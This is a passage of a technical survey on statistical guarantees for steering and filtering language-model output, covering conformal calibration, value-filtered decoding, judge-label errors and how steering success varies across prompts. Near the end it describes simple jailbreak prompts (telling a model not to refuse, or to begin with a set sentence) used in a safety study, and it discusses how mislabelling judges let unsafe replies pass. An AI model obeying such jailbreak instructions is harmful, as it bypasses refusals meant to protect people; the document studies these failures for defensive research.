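The same argument applies to a rule that decides whether to steer. Suppose the rule must steer each prompt where steering would do harm with probability at most 5%. In world B, it can then steer prompts in the region at most 5% of the time, so in world A it can steer them at most 5.05% of the time, even though steering would help there. In the limit, the rule does no better than one that ignores the prompt and steers at random 5% of the time.

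More calibration data doesn't help, because for any number of prompts there is a region small enough to contain none of them. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) proves a related result for outcomes that are partly random, as they are when a model samples its replies. She shows that confidence intervals for the probability of success on each individual prompt have a lower limit on their length that does not depend on the sample size. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reports similar results for the mean outcome given the features of a case. A prompt's expected gain from steering is such a mean.

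The theorem does not apply to prompts that can recur, and in principle any text can. This exception matters in practice only for common prompts. If thousands of users send "hello", the developer can calibrate on that prompt alone. A prompt that turns up once in a million will almost certainly not be among the 500 calibration prompts, so the calculation above still applies.

The theorem also concerns methods that judge a prompt from data on other prompts. A developer can instead test a prompt directly by running the steered model on it repeatedly. If 59 independent replies contain no failure, the failure rate on that prompt is below 5%, with 95% confidence. But someone has to judge all 59 replies, and it would be easier to judge only the one the user will receive.

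The developer can also rule out world B by assuming that the chance of success changes smoothly between similar prompts or follows a known formula. The guarantee then depends on that assumption being true. For steering, smoothness is hard to check, since prompts that look alike to a person may produce quite different activations.

### Every large group at once

A developer might ask for a weaker guarantee, that steering fails on at most 5% of prompts in every group that makes up at least 10% of the total. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, show that this guarantee is also too strong to expect.

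There is one simple way to achieve it. Write $\rho$ for the smallest group size, here 10%, and make the overall failure rate at most $\alpha\rho$. Then for any group $G$ with a share of at least $\rho$,

$$\alpha\rho \;\ge\; \mathbb{P}(\text{failure}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{P}(\text{failure and } X \in G) \;\ge\; \rho\;\mathbb{P}(\text{failure} \mid X \in G),$$

and dividing by $\rho$ gives the result. But this means that the overall failure rate may be at most 0.5%, ten times stricter than the original target. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do substantially better.

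Suppose the prompt alone determines whether steering fails, and it fails on 5% of prompts. Those prompts and an equal number on which steering succeeds form a group that contains 10% of all prompts, and steering fails on half of the group. A guarantee for every group must cover this one, even though nobody would choose it in advance.

### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

The problem becomes manageable once the developer names the groups that matter. In Vovk's method, the developer assigns each case to a category and compares a new case only with calibration cases in the same category. If the data are exchangeable, the error rate within each category is at most $\alpha$. The categories may depend on the outcome as well as the prompt, so the rule for the robots is a special case in which the category is "steering harms".

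In the example of the steering vector that fails on every Welsh request, the developer can set a separate steering strength for each language. If 25 of her 500 calibration prompts are in Welsh and $\alpha = 5\%$, the method picks the largest of the 25 Welsh scores, which is the largest strength that any of those prompts needed. With only 10 Welsh prompts, there would be no finite threshold, and she would have to leave Welsh requests unsteered.

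She can also collect more Welsh prompts. Only cases within the same category have to be exchangeable, so Welsh can make up half of the calibration set even if it makes up 5% of real requests. The added prompts must still resemble the Welsh requests that users send.

Groups may overlap, as when a request in Welsh is also about computer code. If a higher threshold is always safer, the developer can calculate one threshold for each group and apply the highest among the groups a prompt belongs to. The guarantee then still holds for each group, but the threshold will be more cautious than necessary for some prompts.

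Barber and colleagues extend this idea to large families of groups, such as all sets of cases within some distance of a given case. This suits a user who cares about prompts like her own. The guarantee is harder to achieve when the family is more flexible, and a family that can separate the calibration prompts in every possible way brings back the original problem.

A predictor such as SteerBoost can also be used to form groups, because Vovk's categories may depend on a model trained on separate data. The developer sorts new calibration prompts into five bands by their predicted chance of success and measures the failure rate in each band. Suppose the top band contains 100 prompts with 2 failures. At 95% confidence, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is about 6% for this band alone, or about 8% if the bounds for all five bands must hold together. She could then steer only the prompts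 in the top band. The guarantee applies to prompts in that band as a group, and it holds even if the predicted probabilities are inaccurate.

### Guarantees over a class of features

Some properties of a prompt, such as its length, do not divide naturally into groups. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) develops guarantees over a chosen class of features for such cases. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) states the underlying condition. If $F$ is 1 when the method fails and 0 otherwise, it reads

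$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(X)\,(F-\alpha)\big] = 0,$$

where $h$ is a function of the prompt $X$. If $h$ is 1 for every prompt, the condition sets the overall failure rate to $\alpha$. If $h$ is 1 for Welsh prompts and 0 for others, it sets the failure rate on Welsh prompts to $\alpha$. Requiring it for every possible $h$ would amount to a guarantee for each prompt, which is impossible. But a developer can ask for it over a short list of features and all their weighted sums.

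To get close to this, she can let the threshold vary with the prompt. She chooses features $h_1, \dots, h_d$, sets the threshold to $t(x) = \sum_j \beta_j h_j(x)$, and fits the weights $\beta_j$ by quantile regression, a version of regression that estimates a percentile instead of an average. At the best fit, the failures on the calibration prompts satisfy

$$\sum_i h_j(x_i)\,(F_i - \alpha) \approx 0 \quad\text{for every feature } j,$$

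where $F_i$ is 1 if the score of prompt $i$ exceeds its threshold. The sum is only approximately zero because a few prompts lie exactly on the threshold. An exact guarantee for a new prompt also requires the fit to treat that prompt in the same way as the calibration prompts, since otherwise exchangeability does not apply.

The choice of features determines what the guarantee covers. Suppose the developer includes a constant and the length of the prompt. The two conditions then imply that the prompts on which steering fails have the same average length as prompts in general, so the failures cannot all be long prompts, though they could all be of medium length.

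## Controlling the generated text instead of the activations

A developer can also leave the activations alone and select from the model's output, which avoids relying on a change in the activations to change the text. Two methods from 2026 do this with a conformal guarantee. One rejects individual tokens while the model writes, and the other chooses among finished replies.

### Rejecting tokens that lead towards unsafe replies

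*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that checks each token before adding it to the reply. The value $V_t$ is the probability that the whole reply will be safe if the model continues as usual after token $t$. The system draws a token from the model's usual distribution and accepts it if this value is at or above a threshold $c$. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the drawn token with the highest value.

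If every token passes at the first draw, the reply is what the model would have written anyway. The three comparison methods in the paper's experiments reweight or rescore the tokens at every step, and they changed every reply.

Einbinder and colleagues call an intervention unnecessary if the model's own reply would have been safe. If the values are exact, they can bound how often this happens. Among replies that end safely, the odds of an unsafe ending, $(1-V_t)/V_t$, form a martingale, which means that their expected next value always equals their current one. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at $a$ ever reaches $b$ with probability at most $a/b$. For a prompt with a safe reply in a share $p$ of cases, the odds start at $(1-p)/p$, and the filter intervenes only if they rise above $(1-c)/c$. So

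$$\mathbb{P}(\text{intervention} \mid \text{safe reply}) \le \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $c = 0.3$, the filter disturbs at most 4.8% of safe replies.

No one knows the exact values. Einbinder and colleagues estimate them with a small neural network that reads the model's activations, and errors in the estimates break the martingale argument. They therefore set $c$ by conformal risk control. The developer collects $n$ safe replies from the unfiltered model and records the lowest estimated value $v_i$ that each one reaches. A filter with threshold $c$ would have disturbed reply $i$ exactly when $v_i < c$. She picks the largest $c$ for which

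$$\#\{i : v_i < c\} \le \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor - 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $n = 200$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $20 - 1 = 19$, so the filter may disturb 19 of the 200 calibration replies. If there are no ties, $c$ is the 20th smallest of the $v_i$. A new safe reply falls below it with probability $20/201$, just under 10%.

This guarantee requires only that the safe calibration replies and the new safe reply are exchangeable. It holds even if the value estimates are poor, but the threshold then has to be lower.

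### Few needless interventions, but how many unsafe replies?

The bound limits only needless interventions. A filter with $c = 0$ never intervenes, so it satisfies the bound for every $\alpha$ but lets every unsafe reply through.

Einbinder and colleagues also prove that if the values are exact and at least one token is always allowed, filtering never lowers the probability of a safe reply on any prompt, and that probability is at least $c$. This holds because removing the tokens with the lowest values cannot lower the average value.

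With exact values, the filter would do much better than this. After the last token, the value is 1 if the reply is safe and 0 if it isn't, so a filter with any positive threshold would never finish an unsafe reply. It also couldn't get stuck after the first token, because the value before each token is the average of the possible values after it. If the value is now at least $c$, some next token keeps it at or above $c$. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the definitions. Any unsafe replies that remain in practice must come from errors in the estimates or from the rule for when all 40 draws fail.

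The estimates missed 31% of the unsafe replies in the HH-RLHF dataset and 41% in BeaverTails, even when Einbinder and colleagues averaged them over the last quarter of each reply and used a cutoff of 0.5.

The table shows the filter's results at different values of $\alpha$. The unfiltered model gave safe replies to 84% of HH-RLHF prompts and 86% of BeaverTails prompts.

| Permitted interventions on safe replies, $\alpha$ | HH-RLHF: replies unchanged | HH-RLHF: safe replies | BeaverTails: replies unchanged | BeaverTails: safe replies |
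|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 85% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 69% | 85.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 48% | 90.0% |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 31% | 92.5% |
| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 15% | 95.0% |

The shares of safe replies have standard errors of 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Safety does not measurably improve on either dataset at $\alpha = 5\%$. A clear gain on HH-RLHF requires an $\alpha$ of 25%, and on BeaverTails the gain is only 4 points even at 45%.

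With $\alpha$ at 5%, the filter changed about 17% of all replies on HH-RLHF. Safe replies can account for only about 4 of those 17 percentage points, because the measured rate of needless interventions stayed close to $\alpha$. The other 13 points must be replies that were originally unsafe, and these were most of the unsafe replies. Yet the share of safe replies did not rise, so most of the new versions were apparently unsafe too. With a low threshold, the filter blocks a token only when the estimate is very low, and the model can continue with something slightly less bad.

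Interventions can also backfire. In one of the paper's examples, the unfiltered model declined to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, while the filtered model began to describe one.

To test how errors in the value estimates affect the filter, Einbinder and colleagues added noise to the estimates, with $\alpha$ set to 45%, 65% or 85%, depending on the dataset. Without added noise, the filter produced 92.5% to 93.5% safe replies at these settings, compared with 79.5% to 90.5% for controlled decoding, which raises the probability of tokens with high values. This result is good, but the guarantee protects few safe replies at these settings, and Einbinder and colleagues themselves advise against setting $\alpha$ to 85%.

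To get a guarantee about unsafe output, a developer has to test the filtered text. The 93.5% safety rate for HH-RLHF means that 13 of 200 replies were unsafe. If the threshold was fixed in advance, the exact binomial bound on the rate of unsafe replies is about 10%, with 95% confidence.

### Deleting claims or choosing a whole reply

Factual errors call for a different approach, because one false sentence can spoil an otherwise fine reply. One remedy is to delete doubtful claims after the model finishes writing. Mohri and Hashimoto's version splits a reply into claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold.

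The developer calibrates the threshold with split conformal prediction. For each calibration reply, she finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. If a reply has a true claim with score 0.95, a false one with 0.8 and a true one with 0.6, the threshold has to be just above 0.8, which also removes the second true claim. She ranks these thresholds and takes the usual conformal percentile. A new reply filtered at this threshold then contains a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$. A high enough threshold always works, because an empty reply contains no false claims.

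Deleting parts of a text can ruin it when the parts depend on one another. If the filter deletes the third step of a proof, the proof may be useless even if every remaining step is true. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps or rejects each reply as a whole.

A second language model estimates, for each claim, the probability that it is correct given that the earlier claims are. The score $S$ of a reply is the product of these numbers. The aim is to sample from the model's own distribution, conditioned on a score of at least $\tau$. If the estimates were perfectly calibrated, $\tau = 1-\alpha$ would be enough. They aren't, so the developer has to choose $\tau$ from data. (The product also penalises length. With 0.95 for every claim, a reply of five claims scores 0.77 and one of ten scores 0.60.)

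On some prompts the model may never write a reply that passes. The method therefore adds an abstention, such as "I don't know who that is", which has a score of 1 and counts as true. The abstention gets weight $\beta$, and $M$ sampled replies share the remaining $1-\beta$ equally. For calibration prompt $i$, let $\ell_{ij}$ be 1 if reply $j$ contains a false claim. The probability of returning a false reply at threshold $\tau$ is

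$$\hat H_i(\tau) = \frac{\frac{1-\beta}{M}\sum_j \mathbf{1}\{S_{ij}\ge\tau\}\,\ell_{ij}}{\beta + \frac{1-\beta}{M}\sum_j \mathbf{1}\{S_{ij}\ge\tau\}}.$$

Emmenegger and colleagues use $M = 20$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so each reply has weight 0.045. If eight replies pass and two are false, the probability of a false reply is $0.09/0.46$, or 19.6%. If a slightly higher threshold excluded one of the true replies, the probability would rise to $0.09/0.415$, or 21.7%.

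The loss is therefore not monotone, and the method has to inflate it, as conformal risk control does for such losses. The inflation has little downside here, because the strictest threshold leaves only the abstention, which has zero loss.

1. Sample 20 replies to each of $n$ calibration prompts, score their claims and label each reply as true or false.
2. Compute $\hat H_i(\tau)$ for each prompt and inflate it to $\bar H_i(\tau) = \sup_{\tau'\ge\tau}\hat H_i(\tau')$.
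3. Choose the smallest $\tau$ for which $\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_i \bar H_i(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$.
4. For a new prompt, sample and score 20 replies, discard those below $\tau$, and pick at random among the rest and the abstention, using the same weights.

If the prompts are exchangeable, the output contains a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$, averaged over calibration sets and new prompts. This guarantee holds exactly for the four steps above, but only in the limit of many replies per calibration prompt for samples from the conditioned distribution itself.

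The difference matters if a developer wants to save computation by drawing replies one at a time until one passes. Emmenegger and colleagues tested this with a limit of 50 draws. When they counted every prompt that reached the limit as a false reply, the method missed its strictest targets for small $\beta$ but met them at $\beta = 0.1$ and $0.2$. When the system abstained at the limit, it met the targets for every $\beta$ they tried.

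### Results on biographies and mathematics

Emmenegger and colleagues compared their method with claim filtering on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, all written by Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o scored the claims and GPT-5.4 supplied the labels. Both methods met their targets on both tasks, but their replies differed in usefulness.

In mathematics, claim filtering left many proofs incomplete even when the target was for at least 60% of replies to contain no false step, and stricter targets made this worse. With posterior sampling, by contrast, the share of answered problems with complete and correct solutions rose as the target became stricter.

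For the biographies, a language model judge rated the answers from posterior sampling at strict targets as more complete and helpful than the filtered ones, and both as fluent. But claim filtering scored higher when the average included abstentions, because the judge rated a heavily cut biography above none. Among the biographies that each method returned, slightly fewer were entirely true with posterior sampling.

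Both methods meet the same target, but claim filtering removes sentences from nearly all replies, while posterior sampling leaves replies to easy prompts unchanged and abstains on hard prompts. Posterior sampling also abstains on at least 10% of prompts overall, because the abstention keeps its weight of 0.1 even when all 20 replies pass. Abstentions count as successes under the guarantee, so it does not limit the share of false replies among those users receive.

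### Using the same calibration for steering

The calibration step in posterior sampling uses only the replies, their scores and their losses. A developer can therefore replace the plain model with a steered or edited one, sample 20 replies to each prompt, and follow the same four steps. The loss can measure whatever she wants to control, such as whether a reply gives dangerous instructions.

She can also mix replies from different models. The proof requires whole batches of replies to be exchangeable across prompts, and they are if she builds each batch the same way. For example, she could take ten replies from the unsteered model and ten from the steered one, and the system would return one that passes. If she later changes the steering vector or its strength, the replies change too, and she has to calibrate again.

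The value filter could be adapted to switch on a steering vector, instead of rejecting a token, when the estimated value falls below $c$. Whether a reply's estimated value ever falls below $c$ depends only on the unsteered model, so the bound on needless interventions holds for any vector at any strength without a new calibration. For the same reason, the bound gives no information about whether the steering works.

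### Batches and random weights

These methods can require many labelled replies. In the biography experiment, each calibration set had 12,640 replies, 20 for each of 632 subjects. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses two variants of conformal risk control intended to get more out of a limited calibration set. The variants set a gate that releases an answer only if its score is at least $\lambda$.

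Both variants divide the calibration examples into $G$ batches. The bootstrapped variant draws examples from each batch at random, with replacement, and averages their losses. The randomized variant takes a weighted average of all losses in the batch, with random weights that sum to one. In both cases, the rule treats each batch as a single example with loss $L_g$:

$$\frac{1}{G+1}\sum_{g=1}^{G} L_g(\lambda) + \frac{1}{G+1} \le \alpha.$$

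The guarantee on the expected loss still holds because the average loss of an unused batch has the same expectation as the loss of a new example. The guarantee requires independent batches and a loss that never rises as the gate gets stricter.

Batching requires a larger correction. With 500 examples and $\alpha = 5\%$, the ordinary rule allows an average loss of up to 4.8%. With 25 batches of 20, the limit drops to 1.2%, and with fewer than 19 batches, the only option is a fallback setting known to be safe. Resampling also adds no information about new prompts, but the random weights remove ties between possible thresholds. Pang and colleagues found that these weights gave the most stable threshold in a test on ambiguous questions.

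The choice of score had a large effect. Pang and colleagues measured how much less severe the factual errors were in released answers than in withheld ones. At $\alpha = 20\%$, the reduction was 46.5% when the score was a language model's grade and 86% when it was an answer's similarity to other answers to the same question. A fixed cutoff on the grade gave a reduction of only about 9%. The similarity score may have had an advantage because the researchers deliberately added noisy answers to the test set, and such answers tend to differ from the others.

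In this experiment, the gate uses the language model's grade only to select which answers to release. The loss comes from comparing each answer with reference answers, so a bad grader makes the gate less useful but cannot invalidate the guarantee. It could do so if a language model supplied the loss.

### When a judge supplies the labels

In the two decoding papers, language models labeled whether replies were safe or true. The guarantees therefore apply to those labels, and they would hold even if the labels were inaccurate.

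If a judge misses 10% of failures and never raises a false alarm, the true failure rate is $1/0.9$ times the rate at which it reports failures. Suppose a developer tests one steering strength on 500 prompts and the judge reports 25 failures. The exact upper bound of about 7% applies to the rate at which the judge would report failures, so the bound on the true rate is nearly 8%. To keep true failures below 5%, she has to keep reported failures below 4.5%, which at 95% confidence allows 14 reported failures in 500 instead of 16.

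Most judges also raise false alarms. If a judge misses a share $a$ of failures and wrongly flags a share $b$ of successes, a true failure rate $r$ produces a reported rate of

$$q = (1-a)\,r + b\,(1-r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{q-b}{1-a-b}.$$

At a true failure rate of 5%, a judge that misses 10% of failures still overestimates the rate if it wrongly flags more than about 0.5% of successes. The upper bound on the reported rate is then also valid for the true rate, but looser than necessary.

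A larger problem is that the judge's errors depend on the intervention. Suppose one steering strength fails on 5% of prompts and the judge misses a tenth of these failures, so the measured failure rate is 4.5%. A stronger setting fails on 8%, but its failures are garbled instructions that the judge misclassifies as refusals half the time, so the measured rate is 4%. A developer who trusts the judge picks the worse setting. Learn then Test does not prevent this, because it corrects for random variation in which prompts are sampled, not for systematic errors by the judge.

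Value-filtered decoding is exposed to this problem. The same 8-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the training data for the value estimates, selected the safe replies for calibration and scored the final results. If the model regularly mislabels some kind of unsafe reply as safe, the filter learns to let that kind through, and the measured safety does not fall.

Einbinder and colleagues compared the judge with their own labels on a balanced sample of 280 replies and agreed with it on 256, or 91%. They had refined the judge's instructions by inspecting examples, so agreement on new kinds of replies may be lower. They do not report how many of the 24 disagreements were unsafe replies that the judge called safe. Suppose the judge called 140 of the 280 replies safe and was wrong about 12 of them. Then 8.6% of the replies it called safe would be unsafe, which is more than the 6.5% of replies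 it flagged on HH-RLHF at $\alpha = 45\%$.

### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

The developer could estimate the judge's miss rate by having people label a small random sample of replies from the same intervention. The estimate is imprecise when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 5%, 200 labeled replies contain about ten failures. If the judge misses one of the ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

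It is better to estimate directly the fraction of all replies that are failures the judge missed. The true failure rate is at most this fraction plus the fraction the judge flags. Suppose the judge flags 225 of 5,000 replies, or 4.5%, and people check a random 200 and find ten failures, one of which the judge missed.

| Evidence | Upper bound at 95% confidence | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 verdicts by the judge | 5.0% | Reported failures |
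| 200 human labels | 8.3% | True failures |
| Both together | 7.9% | True failures |

For the last row, each of the two rates gets half of the 5% error probability. The bounds are 5.1% for reported failures and 2.8% for overlooked ones, for a total of 7.9%. The improvement over human labels alone is small because one overlooked failure in 200 is compatible with a true rate more than five times as high.

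The judge helps more with the estimate itself. The developer can take the judge's failure rate on all 5,000 replies and add the average difference between human and judge on the 200:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{5000}\sum_{i=1}^{5000} J_i + \frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200}(H_i - J_i) = 4.5\% + 0.5\% = 5\%,$$

where $J_i$ and $H_i$ are 1 if the judge or the human reports a failure, and the second sum runs over the replies that people checked. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Its standard error here is about 0.6 percentage points, against 1.5 for the 200 human labels alone, and matching it without the judge would take about 1,400 human labels. The usual confidence interval of about two standard errors is not reliable in this case, though, because the correction rests on a single disagreement.

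When human labels are scarce, the developer can also use the judge to choose among as many strengths, layers and vectors as she likes, then commit to that choice and have people label its replies to new prompts. She needs no correction for the search because only one candidate is tested on these labels, and the judge's errors cannot invalidate the bound.

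## How steering and editing success varies across prompts

How evenly an intervention works across prompts affects what a developer can conclude from its average success rate. Several groups have measured this variation.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about the persona a model adopts. They used two chat models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion. For each dataset, they built one difference-of-means vector from the desired and the opposite answers and tested it on held-out questions.

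A model gives each possible answer a logit, a raw score that it converts into a probability. Let $m(\lambda)$ be the logit of the desired answer minus the logit of the opposite one at steering strength $\lambda$. Tan and colleagues computed $m$ at seven strengths from $-1.5$ to $1.5$ and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call the steerability. If the slope is negative, steering makes the desired answer less likely.

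The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets nearly half of the questions had a negative slope. An average can hide this variation. For example, if two thirds of the questions gain 2 logits and the rest lose 1, the mean is still a gain of 1 logit.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets of this kind with the same Llama model. They built each vector from 250 questions, tested it on 500 others, and compared $m(1)$ with $m(0)$. Steering moved about a third of all questions in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% on the best dataset to 50% on the worst.

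These shares differ from failure rates measured by a 0/1 loss on the output. If $m$ falls from 4 to 3, the probability of the desired answer (out of the two) drops from 98% to 95%, and the user will most likely not notice. If $m$ rises from −4 to −3, steering has worked as intended, but the probability of the desired answer is still just 5%.

Some of the variation comes from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B stood for the desired answer, so that the vector would not just encode a letter. In many datasets, steering still worked better when the desired answer had one particular letter, and that letter differed between datasets. Whether the desired answer was "Yes" or "No" had a similar effect. These two features explained much of the variance in steerability in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

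### What a calibration set averages over

A bound calibrated on one dataset allows for differences between the dataset's prompts. The bound is equally valid whether a steering vector fails with probability 10% on every prompt or always fails on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest, because in both cases it fails on a randomly drawn prompt with probability 10%.

Averages within one dataset are also quite reproducible. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models chose between two answers to each question, and Raj measured the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. Across 109 settings, the mean gain was 12.5 percentage points on the questions used to choose the settings and 12.4 points on new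 ones. For a single setting, the two figures differed by 1.9 points on average.

A calibration set from one dataset contains no information about differences between datasets. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, each dataset also had its own vector. If steering moves 15 of 500 questions the wrong way on the best dataset, the exact 95% upper bound on the true share is about 4.6% for that vector and similar questions. For another behaviour, the true share may be 50%.

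Pooling the data doesn't solve this, because the 36 datasets supply 18,000 test questions but only 36 behaviours. To guarantee something about a 37th, a developer could apply split conformal prediction, scoring each dataset by its share of questions that move the wrong way. At $\alpha = 5\%$, the bound is the 36th smallest score, which is the largest, 50%. She could promise only that at most half of the new behaviour's questions will move the wrong way, and even this requires the behaviour to be exchangeable with the 36 that the researchers happened to use.

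### Predicting which behaviours can be steered

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a vector works. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the activations for the desired and the opposite answer to question $i$, and let $v$ be the average of these differences, which is the steering vector. The first predictor is directional agreement,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \cos(d_i, v),$$

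which is high when the individual differences point the same way. The second is separability. They project all activations onto the line through the two class means and compute

$$d' = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sigma},$$

the distance between the means divided by the spread within the classes. Datasets with higher values had larger average effects and fewer wrong-way questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also reports that both properties predict steering success with statistical significance.

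Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict this. They steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 towards 50 behaviours, from writing in capitals to impersonating Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies. The separation between positive and negative examples correlated at −0.045 with the average trait score. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a strong relation is unlikely.

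However, the two groups measured different things. Bas and Novak's paper describes its separation measure once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores, and neither version divides by the spread. A large difference between two means is of little use if the examples are spread even more widely. The outcomes also differ, since Braun and colleagues measured a shift in logits and Bas and Novak used a judge's score for free text. The size of a difference is thus a poor guide to steering success, while agreement and $d'$ have some support, mostly from multiple-choice questions.

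Bas and Novak also compared steering with instructing the same model to show the desired behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 100, steering scored slightly higher for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for undesirable behaviours such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It scored much lower for stock characters such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7) and for public figures (51.4 against 89.1). They suggest that steering can amplify a disposition but cannot supply the knowledge needed for an impersonation.

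This ranking of behaviour types is somewhat uncertain. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, stock characters reached some of the highest scores and personality traits peaked lower, the reverse of the comparison above. Public figures came last in both comparisons.

### The inverted U

In the same experiments, Bas and Novak built vectors from 200 examples per behaviour, added them at layer 15, and tried strengths from 1 to 20. The trait score rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength, then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell as strength increased, approaching zero at the highest strengths.

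Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory predicts such a rise and fall for individual words, but it also predicts that the total probability of the concept never falls. The judge's scores did fall, possibly because the judge has to find the trait in a whole reply and will not find it in garbled text, even if many of the words belong to the concept.

The best steering strength varied by behaviour. Most behaviours scored best at low strengths, while a few, mainly involving formatting, benefited from stronger steering. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could also be used at greater strengths. Developers therefore cannot assume that a strength that works for one behaviour will work for another, or even for a different version of the same vector.

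Averaged over all trials, steering lowered relevance to 44 and coherence to 49, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompting. These averages may include steering strengths that nobody would choose, so they probably overstate the damage from a well-tuned vector.

### Side effects on other abilities

Raj measured side effects at strengths chosen to limit them. For each behaviour, Raj selected a layer, then picked the strength with the largest gain, subject to a limit on the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks: MMLU, a set of science questions, and a set of questions about everyday situations. A strength was allowed if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed above the limit on all three. Raj then froze the setting and repeated both tests on new questions.

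Of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, only 24 had any usable strength with a permitted loss of 1 percentage point, and only 9 of these passed again on new questions. At 3 points, 40 of 55 passed again, and at 5 points, 43 of 56 did. Nearly all the failures at the 1-point limit were on the benchmarks, since 23 of the 24 combinations still changed the behaviour as intended.

A setting can fail the second test without doing too much damage. Suppose steering changes 5% of the answers on a benchmark of 1,500 questions, as many for the better as for the worse. True accuracy is unchanged, but the lower confidence bound is about 1 percentage point below the measured change. If the test allows a 1-point loss, this setting would pass only about half the time on each benchmark, and less often on all three. Raj raises the same reservation. The procedure also tends to select steering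 strengths close to the allowed limit, because it chooses the strongest effect that passes.

A guarantee on a side-effect loss covers only the abilities included in that loss, and the settings did more damage to abilities outside it. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. However, the test had only 64 problems, and the decline was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by 6.6%.

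In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the target concept. They also averaged the side effects on eleven measures, including fluency, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

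Any form of activation steering that expressed the concepts more clearly than a good prompt also caused larger side effects on average. One of the strongest methods raised the larger model's concept score by 1.3 points but caused an average loss equal to 12% of each measure's range. This average gives all eleven side effects equal weight, and the methods ranked differently on different side effects. A developer who cares about only a few side effects should compare the methods on those directly.

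### One vector, different prompts

Tan and colleagues also tested vectors on prompts that differed from those used to build them. They added instructions for or against the behaviour to the user's message, sometimes in conflict with the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation. Vectors that worked well on the original questions mostly still worked, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. Tan and colleagues point out that this is a problem because developers want to steer models towards behaviour they do not normally show.

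Raj found a larger loss of effect when vectors were used on a different subject. Raj tested sycophancy vectors built from questions about politics on questions about language research, and vice versa. Some vectors were meant to increase sycophancy and others to reduce it. Sycophancy moved in the intended direction in 14 of 16 tests, and clearly so in nine. Vectors with a clear effect on their own subject typically kept a little under half of that effect on the other.

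Free text was harder still. Raj had a language model score replies to 24 prompts per behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4, with these averages:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy responded to steering in both directions. Steering away from hallucination (making things up) slightly increased it, although the same settings had been chosen because they worked on multiple-choice questions. The test used only 24 prompts, and nobody checked the judge's scores against human ones, but a developer who calibrates on multiple-choice questions still cannot assume that the result holds for essays.

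Steering can have the same intended effect in another language but worse side effects. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on English prompts, then used the same strength on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. With a plain difference-of-means vector in the smaller Gemma model, the concept score rose by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages. Relevance, also scored from 0 to 2, fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. Relevance fell more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods compared. The developer with a few Welsh users would therefore have to measure side effects in Welsh too.

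### Steering and jailbreaks

Some side effects appear only on prompts that a developer may not think to test. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness, which have no obvious connection with refusing harmful requests. They steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and gave them 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They tested each request in plain form and with two simple jailbreaks: an instruction not to apologise or refuse, and an instruction to begin the reply with a set sentence. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was unsafe.

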